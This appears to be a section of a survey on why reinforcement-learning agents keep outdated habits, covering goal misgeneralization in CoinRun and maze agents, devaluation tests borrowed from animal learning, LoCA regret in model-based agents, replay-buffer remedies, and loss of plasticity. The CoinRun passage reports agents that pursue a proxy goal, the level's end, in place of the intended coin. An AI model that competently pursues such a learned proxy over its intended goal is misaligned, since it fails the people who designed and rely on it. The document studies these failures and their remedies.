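The agent acts perfectly during training whatever $\alpha$ is, so its reward does not favor the first encoding. In a new level, the agent misreads the second encoding, and only $\alpha=1$ still works. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the reliance on the second encoding. In experiments with longer tasks, agents did worse on new levels when the second encoding was larger. Adding layers to the network reduced the problem, even though it did not change which rules the network could express.

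This result bears on which representation training will find, a question that the theory of policy confounding leaves open. In the linear problem, the outcome depends on the starting weights and the shape of the network as well as the data. However, the proof applies to a network that initially relies somewhat on the misleading input, and it does not explain why a network would stop using a good input it already relies on.

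### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of an agent going to where its target used to be. The experiment used CoinRun, a game in which an agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. PPO agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

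Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. All ten agents, trained with different random seeds, behaved this way. But they missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin apparently still had some influence on them.

The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. If the agent had got stuck or run into enemies, its skills would have failed to generalize instead. The Pong agents that can no longer return the ball are closer to this failure of skills.

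"Run to the end" could mean running to the wall or simply running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable, and the agents kept going right and passed through it in all 114 cases. A PPO agent also has a critic, which estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to them. The critic and the part that chose the actions had therefore learned different cues, which is a reason not to infer from an agent's value estimates what its actions depend on.

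When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often in the test, and raising that percentage helped further. At 2%, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost an average of at most 0.2 out of 10 points per level. Rare exceptions can therefore be enough to keep an agent using a cue, at least if they continue throughout training.

Results were less encouraging in a maze experiment, where agents trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agents stopped relying on location only if the region was quite large. The coin and maze results probably differ because a coin placed anywhere in the level can be far from the wall, whereas an agent that heads for the corner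 still gets close to cheese in a small region around it.

### Where the misleading correlation comes from

The Pong, Sonic and CoinRun agents all seem to have a habit, because they keep doing what used to work, but their cues became reliable for different reasons. One way to tell these reasons apart is to check whether an agent moving at random in the original training game would encounter the same correlation.

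| Cue | What makes it reliable in training | Would a random agent find it reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's paddle shows the ball's height in Pong | The game's program moves the paddle towards the ball | Yes |
| The coin is at the right-hand end in CoinRun | The designers put it there in every training level | Yes |
| The timer shows how far Sonic has got | The agent runs through the level in much the same way each time | No |

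Only the timer is a case of policy confounding. It resembles the clock in "Watch the Time", and it would stop being a reliable guide if Sonic stood still for ten seconds. Its reliability depends on the level having the same layout each time as well as on the agent's policy. The game's program scrolls the background backwards as Sonic moves forwards, whatever the agent's policy.

The source of a correlation determines which remedies can work. Random actions, large replay buffers and restarts from old positions can weaken the link between the timer and Sonic's position. They can't teach a CoinRun agent that the coin might be elsewhere, because it never is during training. They also do little in Pong, because the opponent follows the ball even in the agent's earliest games. To weaken these correlations, researchers have to change the training levels in CoinRun and the opponent's program in Pong.

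Delfosse and colleagues conclude from the results in Ms. Pac-Man that the agents follow a remembered pattern instead of navigating. This failure has more than one origin, because the designers provided the fixed maze but the agent's policy determines which routes through it become familiar. Starting the agent in an unusual part of the original maze would help to show whether it had learned the whole maze, in which case it would cope, or only its own route.

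Goal misgeneralization describes a kind of behaviour, and policy confounding is one possible cause of it. The coffee robot returning with copies looks much like the CoinRun agent running past the coin, since both act competently, but only the robot's misleading cue came from its own policy.

### Whether an altered game is a new task

One objection to these experiments is that the altered game is a new task. An agent that has only seen moving cars has had no chance to learn what to do about stopped ones. CoinRun's reward was for the coin, but in the training levels "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same points. Langosco and colleagues accept that in such cases the training levels do not determine which rule the agent learns, and that the result then depends on which rule the learning method favours.

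Blüml and colleagues answer with the human scores, which show that people can usually handle the changes without further training. This is good evidence that most of the altered games are not harder for people, but the comparison favors people in several ways. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents could not. They also played it last, when they had the most practice. Example instructions for Freeway told players, "All cars are stopped." Players also already knew from ordinary life how balls and cars behave.

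Some of the human improvements are also less impressive than they look. In Pong, people lost by 15 points before the change and by 12 after it, and the confidence intervals overlap. They did only slightly better than the PPO agents in the altered game. The PPO agents had been far better at the original game, so their scores could drop much further. In Asterix, people's scores rose about fifteenfold when they played as a different character, but a random agent's score also rose more than ninefold, so much of the gain probably came from the altered game's scoring.

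Another way to check the difficulty of altered games is to train new agents on them. Delfosse and colleagues did this in 2024, training PPO agents for 10 million frames. In the altered Pong, the new agents won by 18.1 points, while agents trained on the original lost by 12.6. The altered game was therefore no harder to learn, and training on the original had prepared agents badly for it.

The same check gave a different result in Kangaroo, where the player controls a mother kangaroo who can earn points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit or reaching her baby. With the monkeys and coconuts gone, people can walk safely to the baby, but PPO agents trained on this version from the start still scored zero. Removing the monkeys makes the game easier for people but can make it harder for an agent that learns by trial and error, because the agent can no longer earn its first points by punching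 them. The original agents' score of zero therefore doesn't show that they were ignoring anything. They had probably never learned the way to the baby because they earned their points in other ways.

The results support the view that these agents lack people's flexibility, although the paper's title is broader than its evidence, which comes from agents trained from scratch on one game each. The results are weaker evidence that a shortcut caused each failure. The evidence for that is strongest in Pong, where the researchers had identified a specific cue and changed it.

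The objection is weaker against policy confounding, because the situations where the agent fails, such as the coffee robot's detour through the printer room, were part of the original task.

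## Experiments that change the reward

The altered games changed what an agent saw or what its actions did. Other experiments change only the reward for its behaviour. An agent that then behaves as before may have a habit only in the psychologists' sense, and tests for that kind of habit began with animals.

### Three tests from animal learning

In outcome devaluation, an experimenter makes a reward worthless and checks whether the animal still works for it. In 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, giving one group 100 rewarded presses and another 500. He then removed the lever and gave some rats in each group pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until they developed an aversion to the pellets. Finally, he returned the lever, which no longer produced pellets, and counted the presses. The aversion reduced pressing among rats trained for 100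 presses but made little difference among those trained for 500.

Researchers have had trouble reproducing this effect of long training in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018. The students in Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' experiment did not show it either.

The other two tests change the link between the action and the reward. In contingency degradation, the reward arrives whether or not the animal acts, so acting gains it nothing. In omission, the action prevents the reward, so the animal does better by not acting. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues note in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023) that animals usually act less after contingency degradation, but that extensive training makes this adjustment smaller or slower. Damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, partly prevents this inflexibility.

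In a devaluation test, the animal has learned separately that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets make it ill. If it combines these two facts, it can press less from the start of the test. In the other two tests, the animal has to learn the new rule by experience, so the experimenter can measure only how quickly it adjusts.

### Stored values and planning

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained these results with two kinds of learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, as Q-learning does, and corrects it only after taking the action and experiencing the result. A model-based learner stores a model that predicts where each action leads and what reward follows, and it plans by calculating the values from that model. One planning method, value iteration, sets the value of every state in the model to the highest total reward the agent could get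 by taking one action and then continuing from the next state. It repeats this until the values stop changing.

Suppose that pressing a lever earns 0.5 on average, that doing nothing earns 0.1, and that each correction moves a stored value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The lever then stops paying. After $n$ further presses, its stored value is:

$$Q_n = 0.5\times 0.9^{\,n}$$

A model-free learner's estimate of the value of pressing the lever is 0.103 after 15 unrewarded presses and 0.093 after 16, when it first falls below the value of doing nothing. A planner whose model already includes the change in reward stops pressing immediately.

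The number 16 hardly depends on how long the learner has trained. If the lever's value starts at zero, it averages 0.33 after 10 presses, and 12 unrewarded presses undo it. After 50 presses the value is 0.497 and takes 16 unrewarded presses to undo, the same number as after 2,000 presses. Stored values can therefore explain why an animal keeps pressing, but not why 500 presses would produce a stronger habit than 100. A lower learning rate would make the value settle later, but the animal would also be slower to start pressing.

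Daw and colleagues propose that training changes which kind of learning controls the animal. In their account, the brain relies on either planning or stored values, whichever is more certain. Stored values are unreliable at first but improve with experience, while planning always involves some error, so stored values eventually take over. The overtrained rat would then keep pressing because it no longer plans, rather than because its stored value has become harder to correct.

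This is also why Adams needed rats without the aversion for comparison. The lever produced nothing during his test, so a model-free rat would have pressed less and less with or without the aversion. The evidence for a habit is that rats with the aversion pressed as much as rats without it.

Contingency degradation is harder for a model-free learner than the example of the dead lever suggests. Suppose pressing the lever still yields a reward of 0.5, but the same reward now also arrives when the learner does nothing, so doing nothing is worth 0.6. The lever's stored value is still correct, but the stored value of doing nothing, 0.1, is out of date. The learner has to do nothing 16 times before that value rises above 0.5. If it chooses at random on 5% of steps, it does nothing once in 40 steps, so the change takes about 640 steps, and a learner that has stopped exploring would never stop pressing.

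Between storing values and planning there is a compromise, which Carvalho and colleagues review. The successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state $\tilde{s}$ if it starts from state $s$ and follows its policy, with later visits counting for less. The value of $s$ is then a simple sum:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_{\tilde{s}} M^\pi(s,\tilde{s})\,R(\tilde{s})$$

Here $M^\pi$ is the stored expected number of visits to each state, and $R$ is the reward there. If the pellets lose their value, the agent changes one reward, which changes the sum, so it can pass a devaluation test without planning. But the visit counts describe the old policy. If that policy always led to one goal, the expected visits to another goal are zero, so that goal's reward adds nothing to the values even when the agent ought to go there instead. In the experiments below, some agents that do plan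 have a similar weakness.

### Habits from repetition

In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a rival account, in which repetition itself builds a habit, whether or not the action earns a reward. Suppose a habit's strength moves a thousandth of the way towards 1 each time the animal presses a lever, and a thousandth of the way towards zero each time it does something else. Starting from zero, the strength is 0.10 after 100 presses and 0.39 after 500, so it is still growing long after the lever's value has settled. If the reward is then removed, the habit weakens only when the animal does something else.

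Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues built a neural network agent that works on a related principle. It has two networks of the same size, which receive the same inputs. The control network chooses the actions. The default network learns to imitate it, but training also pushes the default network towards simple rules by favouring noisy weights, which can carry less information. The control network pays a penalty for departing from the default. The agent as a whole maximizes:

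$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\,\big[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi\mid\pi_0)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward. $L(\pi_0)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the default policy, $L(\pi\mid\pi_0)$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the control policy to someone who knows the default, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of both lengths. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, which is to choose the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its errors.

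The agent chose between pressing a lever, which gave a reward of 1 with 50% probability, and "leisure", which always gave 0.1. It trained for between 100 and 2,000 trials and then had 750 trials under changed rules. In the omission test, the lever gave nothing and leisure gave an average of 0.6. In the other test, which Moskovitz and colleagues call contingency degradation, the lever stopped giving rewards and leisure still gave 0.1. No reward arrived independently of the lever, so this test is closer to what psychologists call extinction. The longer the agent had trained, the more it kept pressing the lever after the lever stopped giving rewards. Removing the default network weakened this effect. Moskovitz and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't report the numbers.

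A simplified calculation shows why longer training matters here when it did not for stored values. If the control policy is the best possible one under the penalty, its odds of pressing are:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{lever})}{\pi(\text{leisure})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{lever})}{\pi_0(\text{leisure})}\;e^{(r_{\text{lever}}-r_{\text{leisure}})/\alpha}$$

The penalty weight $\alpha$ was 0.1. Once the lever is worthless, the exponent is −1, so the control policy can only divide the default's odds of pressing by about 2.7. If the default presses 99% of the time, the control policy still presses 97% of the time. The default then has to catch up before the odds can fall further. During training the exponent was (0.5 − 0.1)/0.1, or 4, so each round of training, in which the default catches up once, takes four rounds to undo. The odds can also keep growing after a stored value would have stopped at 0.5, at least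 until the pressure for simplicity limits them.

The default network also came to ignore an input. In a grid of four rooms, a cue indicated which of two corners was the goal, and one corner was the goal in 90% of runs. The complete agent could reach either corner. When Moskovitz and colleagues disabled the control network, the default network went to the more common corner regardless of the cue. This is relevant to Suau and colleagues' suggestion that an agent may drop variables that take extra effort to keep. This agent has an explicit penalty for that effort, and its default network dropped the cue even though the cue mattered in a tenth of the runs. The result does not show that PPO or DQN would do the same, since neither has such a penalty.

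The complexity penalty also has benefits. After training on half of the possible goals in the grid, the agent with the penalty found the shortest routes to the other half sooner than one without it. Moskovitz and colleagues regard the lever that stops giving rewards after long training as an adversarial case, in which relying on the past, though generally useful, does harm.

These simulations are weak evidence about engineered agents, because Daw and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, and Moskovitz and colleagues all built their models to account for known findings about animals and people. Moskovitz and colleagues did not train their agent to keep pressing, but they gave it a component that copies its past behaviour and a penalty for departing from the copy. The agent's persistence shows that the copying component and the penalty are enough to produce the effect of long training. A test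 borrowed from animal research helps to establish whether an agent designed only to earn reward also behaves this way.

### A devaluation test for agents that plan

If Daw and colleagues are right about planning, an agent with a model should change its behaviour as soon as it learns that a reward has changed. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) devised a test of this in *The LoCA Regret* (LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation). The test has three phases and uses an environment with two goals, T1 and T2.

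In the first phase, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives a reward of 2. The agent starts from places all over the environment and learns to go to T1 from most of them.

In the second phase, the reward at T1 is only 1. Every run starts in a small zone around T1, and the agent can leave the zone only by reaching T1, which ends the run. The agent therefore learns the new reward at T1 but does not visit the rest of the environment during this phase.

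In the third phase, the agent again starts from all over the environment, and T2 is now usually the better goal. The experimenters check whether the agent goes to T2 straight away.

Although only one reward has changed, the best action changes almost everywhere. In one version, on a 25-by-4 grid, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.97, so the value halves in about 23 steps. The better goal is T1 before the change and T2 after it, except where that goal is at least 23 steps further away than the other.

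The second phase corresponds to making Adams's rats ill. The agent learns, without repeating the journey to the outcome, that the outcome has lost value. It then has to infer that the journey is no longer worthwhile. A model-free agent cannot do this, because its stored values outside the zone don't change until it makes the journey again.

Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much further training an agent needed. They paused training at regular intervals, started the agent about midway between the goals, and recorded the fraction of runs, $f_i$, in which it reached T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret is:

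$$\text{regret}=\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training steps between one check and the next. An agent that goes to T2 from the start has a regret of zero, and one that fails every check for 1,000 steps before succeeding has a regret of 1,000.

In the grid, an agent that learned a model and planned with value iteration had a regret of zero. Its regret was still zero when it learned ten times more slowly, or when an irrelevant input made the number of states five times larger. Q-learning had a regret of 39,520.

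Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a DeepMind system that had mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. The task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was reaching the top of the hill, and T2 was nearly stopping at the bottom. MuZero's lowest regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free relative of Q-learning. MuZero's regret depended on how much it explored. It was as high as 6,120 with other settings, and with a lot of exploration MuZero did not learn the right policy. MuZero adapted faster than the model-free agent but, unlike an ideal planner, did not switch at once. Van Seijen and colleagues call this surprising because the task is so simple.

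They also tried PlaNet, an agent that learns a model from images and searches it for a good sequence of actions. PlaNet could not learn Mountain Car in the first place, so the test could not measure how well it adapted.

### Models that depend on the old policy

A model that is accurate in training can still fail this way if its predictions depend on what the agent usually does. Van Seijen and colleagues showed this in the grid by comparing models that predicted one, two or five steps ahead from the current state and the next action. The table compares the regret of agents that learned the second version of the task from scratch with that of agents that had been through the first two phases.

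| Model predicts | Regret when learning from scratch | Regret after the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps ahead | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Longer predictions helped the agents learn a single task but made them worse at adapting. With a five-step model, the earlier training did not help at all.

For example, suppose that T1 is at the left end of a corridor and T2 at the right, and the agent goes left except when it explores. In the data, a step right is nearly always followed by a step left, so a two-step model predicts that an agent that goes right from the fifth cell will be back there after two steps. According to this model, the agent can hardly make any progress towards T2. The prediction was correct for the old policy, and the second phase does not correct it because the agent never visits the corridor in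 that phase. A one-step model does not have this problem, because where a single step leads does not depend on what the agent does afterwards.

This resembles policy confounding, since the prediction holds only because of how the agent behaves. But the two-step model leaves out the agent's second action, whereas a confounded representation leaves out part of the state.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found a second flaw, in the planning. They compared agents in a version of the grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. Two agents had the same kind of one-step model and updated one stored value at each step, one for a randomly chosen state and the other for the state it was in. Both learned equally well in the first phase, but only the agent that updated random states adapted in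 the second phase. The other agent never left the zone around T1, so it never updated any values outside that zone, although its model contained all the information it needed.

An outdated policy can earn more than one that is only partly up to date. The planners that failed earned less than the model-free Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting T1's reduced reward of 1. Those planners mostly moved back and forth between the goals and collected nothing.

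MuZero has features that resemble both flaws. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that the problem may come from the parts of its model that depend on its policy. Wan and colleagues believe it comes partly from updating values only for the states MuZero visits. Neither group tested its explanation by altering MuZero.

### When old experience becomes false

Wan and colleagues also simplified the test. An agent can relearn quickly in the third phase for reasons unrelated to planning, such as a good representation of images, so they tested agents during the second phase instead, from starting points across the whole environment. An agent passed if it did well in the first phase and eventually came close to the best possible return in the second.

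Wan and colleagues applied this test to PlaNet and to DreamerV2, which learns a policy by practising inside its own model. In the task, Reacher, a two-part arm has to bring its tip to a target and keep it there. They placed two targets in opposite corners and showed the agents the task only as small colour images. Both agents learned to go to the better target in the first phase, and neither adapted in the second.

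One cause was the replay buffer, which stored the experience both agents used to train their models. At the start of the second phase, it was full of visits to T1 that gave a reward of 4. DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward at T1. Both agents also did poorly in the third phase, with the old data still in the buffer.

If the model predicts the average of the stored rewards at T1, and a share $p$ of the stored visits is old, the prediction is $4p + (1-p)$, or $1+3p$. This is higher than T2's reward of 2 when more than a third of the stored visits are old. In a later test with a large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, which is what an even mixture of old and new visits would give, so T1 still seemed the better target.

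Wan and colleagues found that emptying the buffer at the start of each phase and refilling it with 50 runs of random actions did not help. DreamerV2's model then learned the new reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for everywhere else became completely wrong. All the new data came from the zone around T1, and further training on them caused catastrophic forgetting, in which the network overwrote what it had learned about other places.

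In the grid-world experiments, a large buffer protected DQN agents from habits. Suau and colleagues never changed the rewards of the grids, so old experience stayed accurate and the only danger was losing it. In the LoCA test, however, the reward change makes some old experience inaccurate. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest items first, wherever they come from, so it cannot drop the outdated rewards at T1 while keeping the equally old but still accurate information about T2.

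Having a model therefore does not by itself free an agent from its old behaviour. The difficulty comes from how the agent learns and stores its model, not from planning itself. Wan and colleagues modified an older method called linear Dyna to build a Mountain Car agent that did adapt. The agent's model, which is not a neural network, describes each situation with a long list of features. Few of these are active at once, so learning about one place hardly affects predictions about others. They also made the agent plan from situations it had visited, whereas the original method planned from artificial ones. The modified agent came close to the best possible return in the second phase, even when the car's movements were partly random.

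A version with neural networks did not adapt well. Even with the best setting, which used a large buffer and took half of the training examples from moves that had led to a reward, the agent learned an inferior policy. If its model trained longer in the second phase, the model eventually forgot the reward at T2 altogether.

### Deleting only the outdated experience

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) changed the rule for discarding data. When a new experience arrives and their buffer already holds enough from nearby states, it deletes the oldest of those. For instance, if it holds 100 experiences from around T1, 100 new visits there replace all the outdated ones, while the experiences from around T2 remain.

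The method uses a separate network to tell which states are near each other. Early in training, while the agent acts at random, this network learns to give similar codes to states one action apart and different codes to other states. The network then stays fixed, and the buffer compares the codes.

With this buffer, a neural network version of Dyna adapted in Mountain Car and in a small grid presented as an image. PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted in Reacher, and DreamerV2 also adapted when the targets moved to new positions in each run. These two agents train on sequences of experience, so deleting single items would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead erased the outdated rewards and kept the rest of each sequence, so the model could still learn from it how the arm moves.

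The new buffer was also much smaller. In Mountain Car it held about 30,000 experiences at the end, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million. In the image grid, agents with large ordinary buffers came close to the best return for a while during the second phase, when their buffers had gathered enough new visits to T1 to outweigh the old ones and still contained data from elsewhere. As the remaining old data disappeared, the agents forgot the rest of the grid and their returns fell.

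This kind of buffer might also help against habits caused by policy confounding, because it keeps experience from places the agent has stopped visiting. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested their buffer only on changes of reward, so this remains a guess. Any benefit would also depend on how the buffer measures nearness between states. In Key2Door, for example, it would have to treat standing by the door with the key and standing there without it as distant states, or experience of the common case would replace experience of the rare one.

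*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model as well as the data. The agent groups states by the rewards they give and has a separate model, with its own stored data, for each group. In every run it settled on three groups, which were T1, T2 and everywhere else. When the agent receives a reward unlike any it has seen, it identifies the state's group, deletes that group's data and retrains only that model. The models for the other groups do not change, so the agent cannot forget what they contain.

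Agents with partial models adapted much faster than agents with the local buffer, whether they used Dyna, PlaNet or Dreamer. Three complete models took three times as much memory and computing time as one, but a version that shares most of one network and separates only the parts that predict rewards needed about as much as an ordinary agent. Results were similar when Alver and colleagues made the test harder, first by adding random noise to every reward and then by making the area around T1 slippery in the second phase.

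However, the design closely suits the test. The LoCA environments have rewards in only two places, so grouping states by reward separates the part that will change from the parts that will not. It is less clear that the grouping would separate them correctly in a task with many graded rewards, or in one where a route closes and all the rewards stay the same.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out similar limits to their method. They changed only rewards, and they chose tasks in which random actions reach most of the important states. If the environment's dynamics also changed, states that were once close together might no longer be, and the buffer's fixed measure of nearness would become outdated too. The arm in Reacher needs only about 25 actions to reach a target, and they expect longer tasks to require better planning as well as a better buffer. These experiments date from 2020 to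 2024 and do not cover agents built since then.

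## Why further training may leave a habit in place

Many of the agents in the LoCA experiments were still learning when the reward changed, yet they failed to adapt. Further training can fail to correct an agent because the agent never gathers the experience that would show its behaviour to be mistaken, or because it gathers that experience and doesn't learn from it. The first may happen to the coffee robot if its corridor is rarely blocked. In the second case, the robot makes hundreds of coffee trips through the printer room, loses the reward each time and still brings back copies.

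### How slowly a nearly fixed policy corrects itself

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. It takes its old action with probability $p$, although the alternative now earns $\Delta$ more. Policy networks usually compute such a probability from a preference, here $\theta$ for the old action, as $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of the expected reward $J$ is then:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=-p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

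The minus sign means training lowers the preference, as it should. But the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an agent that chooses evenly and about 0.001 for one that takes the old action 99.9% of the time, so the second agent learns about 250 times more slowly from the same difference in reward.

Further training may leave a habit in place mainly because the agent tries the alternative only once in 1,000 choices on average. If training uses advantages, those rare trials supply 99.9% of the expected correction, but a batch of 128 choices has an 88% chance of containing none.

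The correction starts slowly and speeds up, so it is easy to miss at first. If the agent followed the average slope exactly, then halfway through the training needed to make the two actions equally likely, it would still take the old action 99.8% of the time.

An entropy bonus helps less than one might expect, because its gradient also contains the factor $p(1-p)$. If an agent takes the old action 99.9% of the time, a bonus with a weight of 0.03 pushes it towards the alternative about as hard as a reward difference of 0.2 would, and $p(1-p)$ shrinks both pushes. By contrast, a DQN agent with a fixed share of random actions keeps trying the alternative at the same rate, however strongly it prefers the old action.

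The example leaves out shared weights. Because of them, training in one situation can also improve or worsen the agent's choice in another.

### Avoidance that prevents its own correction

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents whose behaviour kept them from encountering evidence against that behaviour. The agents moved through small grid worlds, observed a 7-by-7 area and could turn left, turn right or move forward. They learned with a version of PPO whose value estimate also uses six summary figures, such as the share of threats out of view. Prasad distorted their training in seven ways, each named after a psychiatric disorder. Six changed the reward, and the seventh made the agent discount later rewards more heavily.

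Two distortions led agents to avoid threats. In the "anxiety" task, a valuable goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava, and another goal at the same distance was worth 15% as much but had a safe approach. Ordinary PPO agents chose the valuable goal 73% of the time. Agents that lost a lot of reward whenever a threat was in view never chose the valuable goal. In the "PTSD" task, a tile on the short route to the goal gave a shock, and the agents learned to take a long detour.

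Prasad then trained the most severely affected agents further, five with each distortion removed and five with it still in place. The table shows how they behaved afterwards, as averages between 0 and 1.

| Distortion | Measure | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mania": penalty when threats are out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| "Checking": bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.23 |
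| "Addiction": bonus on a "drug" tile | Time on the tile | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| "Anxiety": penalty when threats are in view | Choice of the valuable goal | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| "PTSD": shock on the short route | Use of the short route | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| "Depression": cost of moving forward | Share of forward moves | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| "Impulsivity": heavier discounting | Choice of the larger, later reward | 0.00 | 0.11 |

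The first three behaviours disappeared. An agent that keeps returning to a checkpoint for a bonus finds that the bonus has gone the next time it returns. But an agent that avoids the lava corridor continues to earn the small reward from the safe goal and gets no evidence that the penalty has ended.

The behaviours that persist all keep the agent from finding out what the alternative is now worth. Avoidance is one of them, and Prasad's summary contrasts it with distorted rewards, whose effects disappear. But the "depressed" agents, which mostly stayed still, and the "impulsive" ones, which kept choosing the nearer reward, also persisted in their behaviour, although neither was avoiding a threat.

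To test a remedy, Prasad penalized the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero, which made the agents try the route they had avoided. Back in the original task, the "anxious" agents chose the valuable goal 93% of the time and the "PTSD" agents took the short route 90% of the time. A bonus for reaching the avoided route had failed because the agents never went there to collect it. The recovery also shows that these networks could still learn once they had the relevant experience, so the second obstacle had not held them back.

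The samples are small. The two averages of 0.20 for avoidance each have a margin of 0.39 either way. Five agents would produce those figures if one recovered fully and the other four did not recover at all. The exposure results come from 15 and 10 agents and are more reliable. Prasad, the preprint's only author, calls the disorders computational analogies and has not validated them against human or animal behaviour. The "anxiety" distortion had no effect in a three-dimensional environment, because ordinary agents already took the safe route there.

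These agents may have used all their inputs correctly but kept an outdated estimate of a route because they no longer took it and so got no new evidence about it. If so, they did not have a habit in the sense of ignoring information. But the same lack of evidence can also keep a habit like the coffee robot's in place.

### When early training spoils later learning

Other agents encounter the evidence and still don't improve. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that overfit their first experiences and then make poor use of later ones. The term "primacy bias" comes from psychology, where it means people's tendency to give too much weight to what they learn first.

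In their most extreme experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using SAC, which normally updates its networks once per step. They let the robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new steps, the robot had still not recovered.

They also tested whether such an agent fails because it collects poor data. They trained SAC agents with nine updates per step, which performed badly, and then gave each agent's replay buffer to a new agent with fresh networks. The new agents improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance, so the old data had evidently been good enough to learn from. However, the new agents also collected their own data, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the old data.

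As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose resetting part or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC they reset everything every 200,000 steps, and for SPR, which learns Atari games from images, they reset only the last of five layers. Agents usually regained their previous performance within a few thousand steps and often then exceeded it. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised SAC's average score from 501 to 656, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. On 26 Atari games, SPR's average rose from 0.380 to 0.478 on the benchmark's scale. Some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, showed no major benefit.

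Resets helped most when agents trained intensively on each piece of data, more than doubling SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. Periodically emptying the replay buffer was very harmful because it left the new network with little to learn from.

One failure shows the difference between the two obstacles. In a task where an agent has to swing up a pole and gets a reward only when it succeeds, some agents made no progress. Nikishin and colleagues found that about 2% of the runs in one such agent's replay buffer had reached the goal, so the agent had found the reward but hadn't learned how to get it again. Agents with resets learned a nearly optimal policy.

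### Networks that stop learning

A network can also become worse at learning without having trained too hard on its first data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this first with images, where the experimenters choose the data and the learner cannot affect them. They made a long series of tasks from 1,000 classes of image. In each task, the network had to tell two classes apart. It trained on 1,200 images and was then scored on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

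On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. They had become worse at learning new examples, which is different from catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses what it learned earlier.

Dohare and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The agent did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Even when the friction never changed, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. An agent's data change as its policy changes, so a network may have to keep adapting even in a fixed environment.

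In the failing networks, most units had become dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active. The remaining activity was less diverse, and the weights had grown. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, reduced the problem in many cases.

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units during ordinary training. It estimates the usefulness $u$ of each unit from its output $h$ and its outgoing weights $w_k$, and updates the estimate at every step:

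$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

A unit that is rarely active, or whose output hardly affects the next layer, gets a low score. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already computes. New units start with a score of zero, so the algorithm exempts them from replacement for a while. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. With this method and slight L2 regularization, the ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps with constant friction.

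The image experiments are the clearest evidence that the network itself can hinder further learning. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder to show in reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns badly also gathers less informative data.

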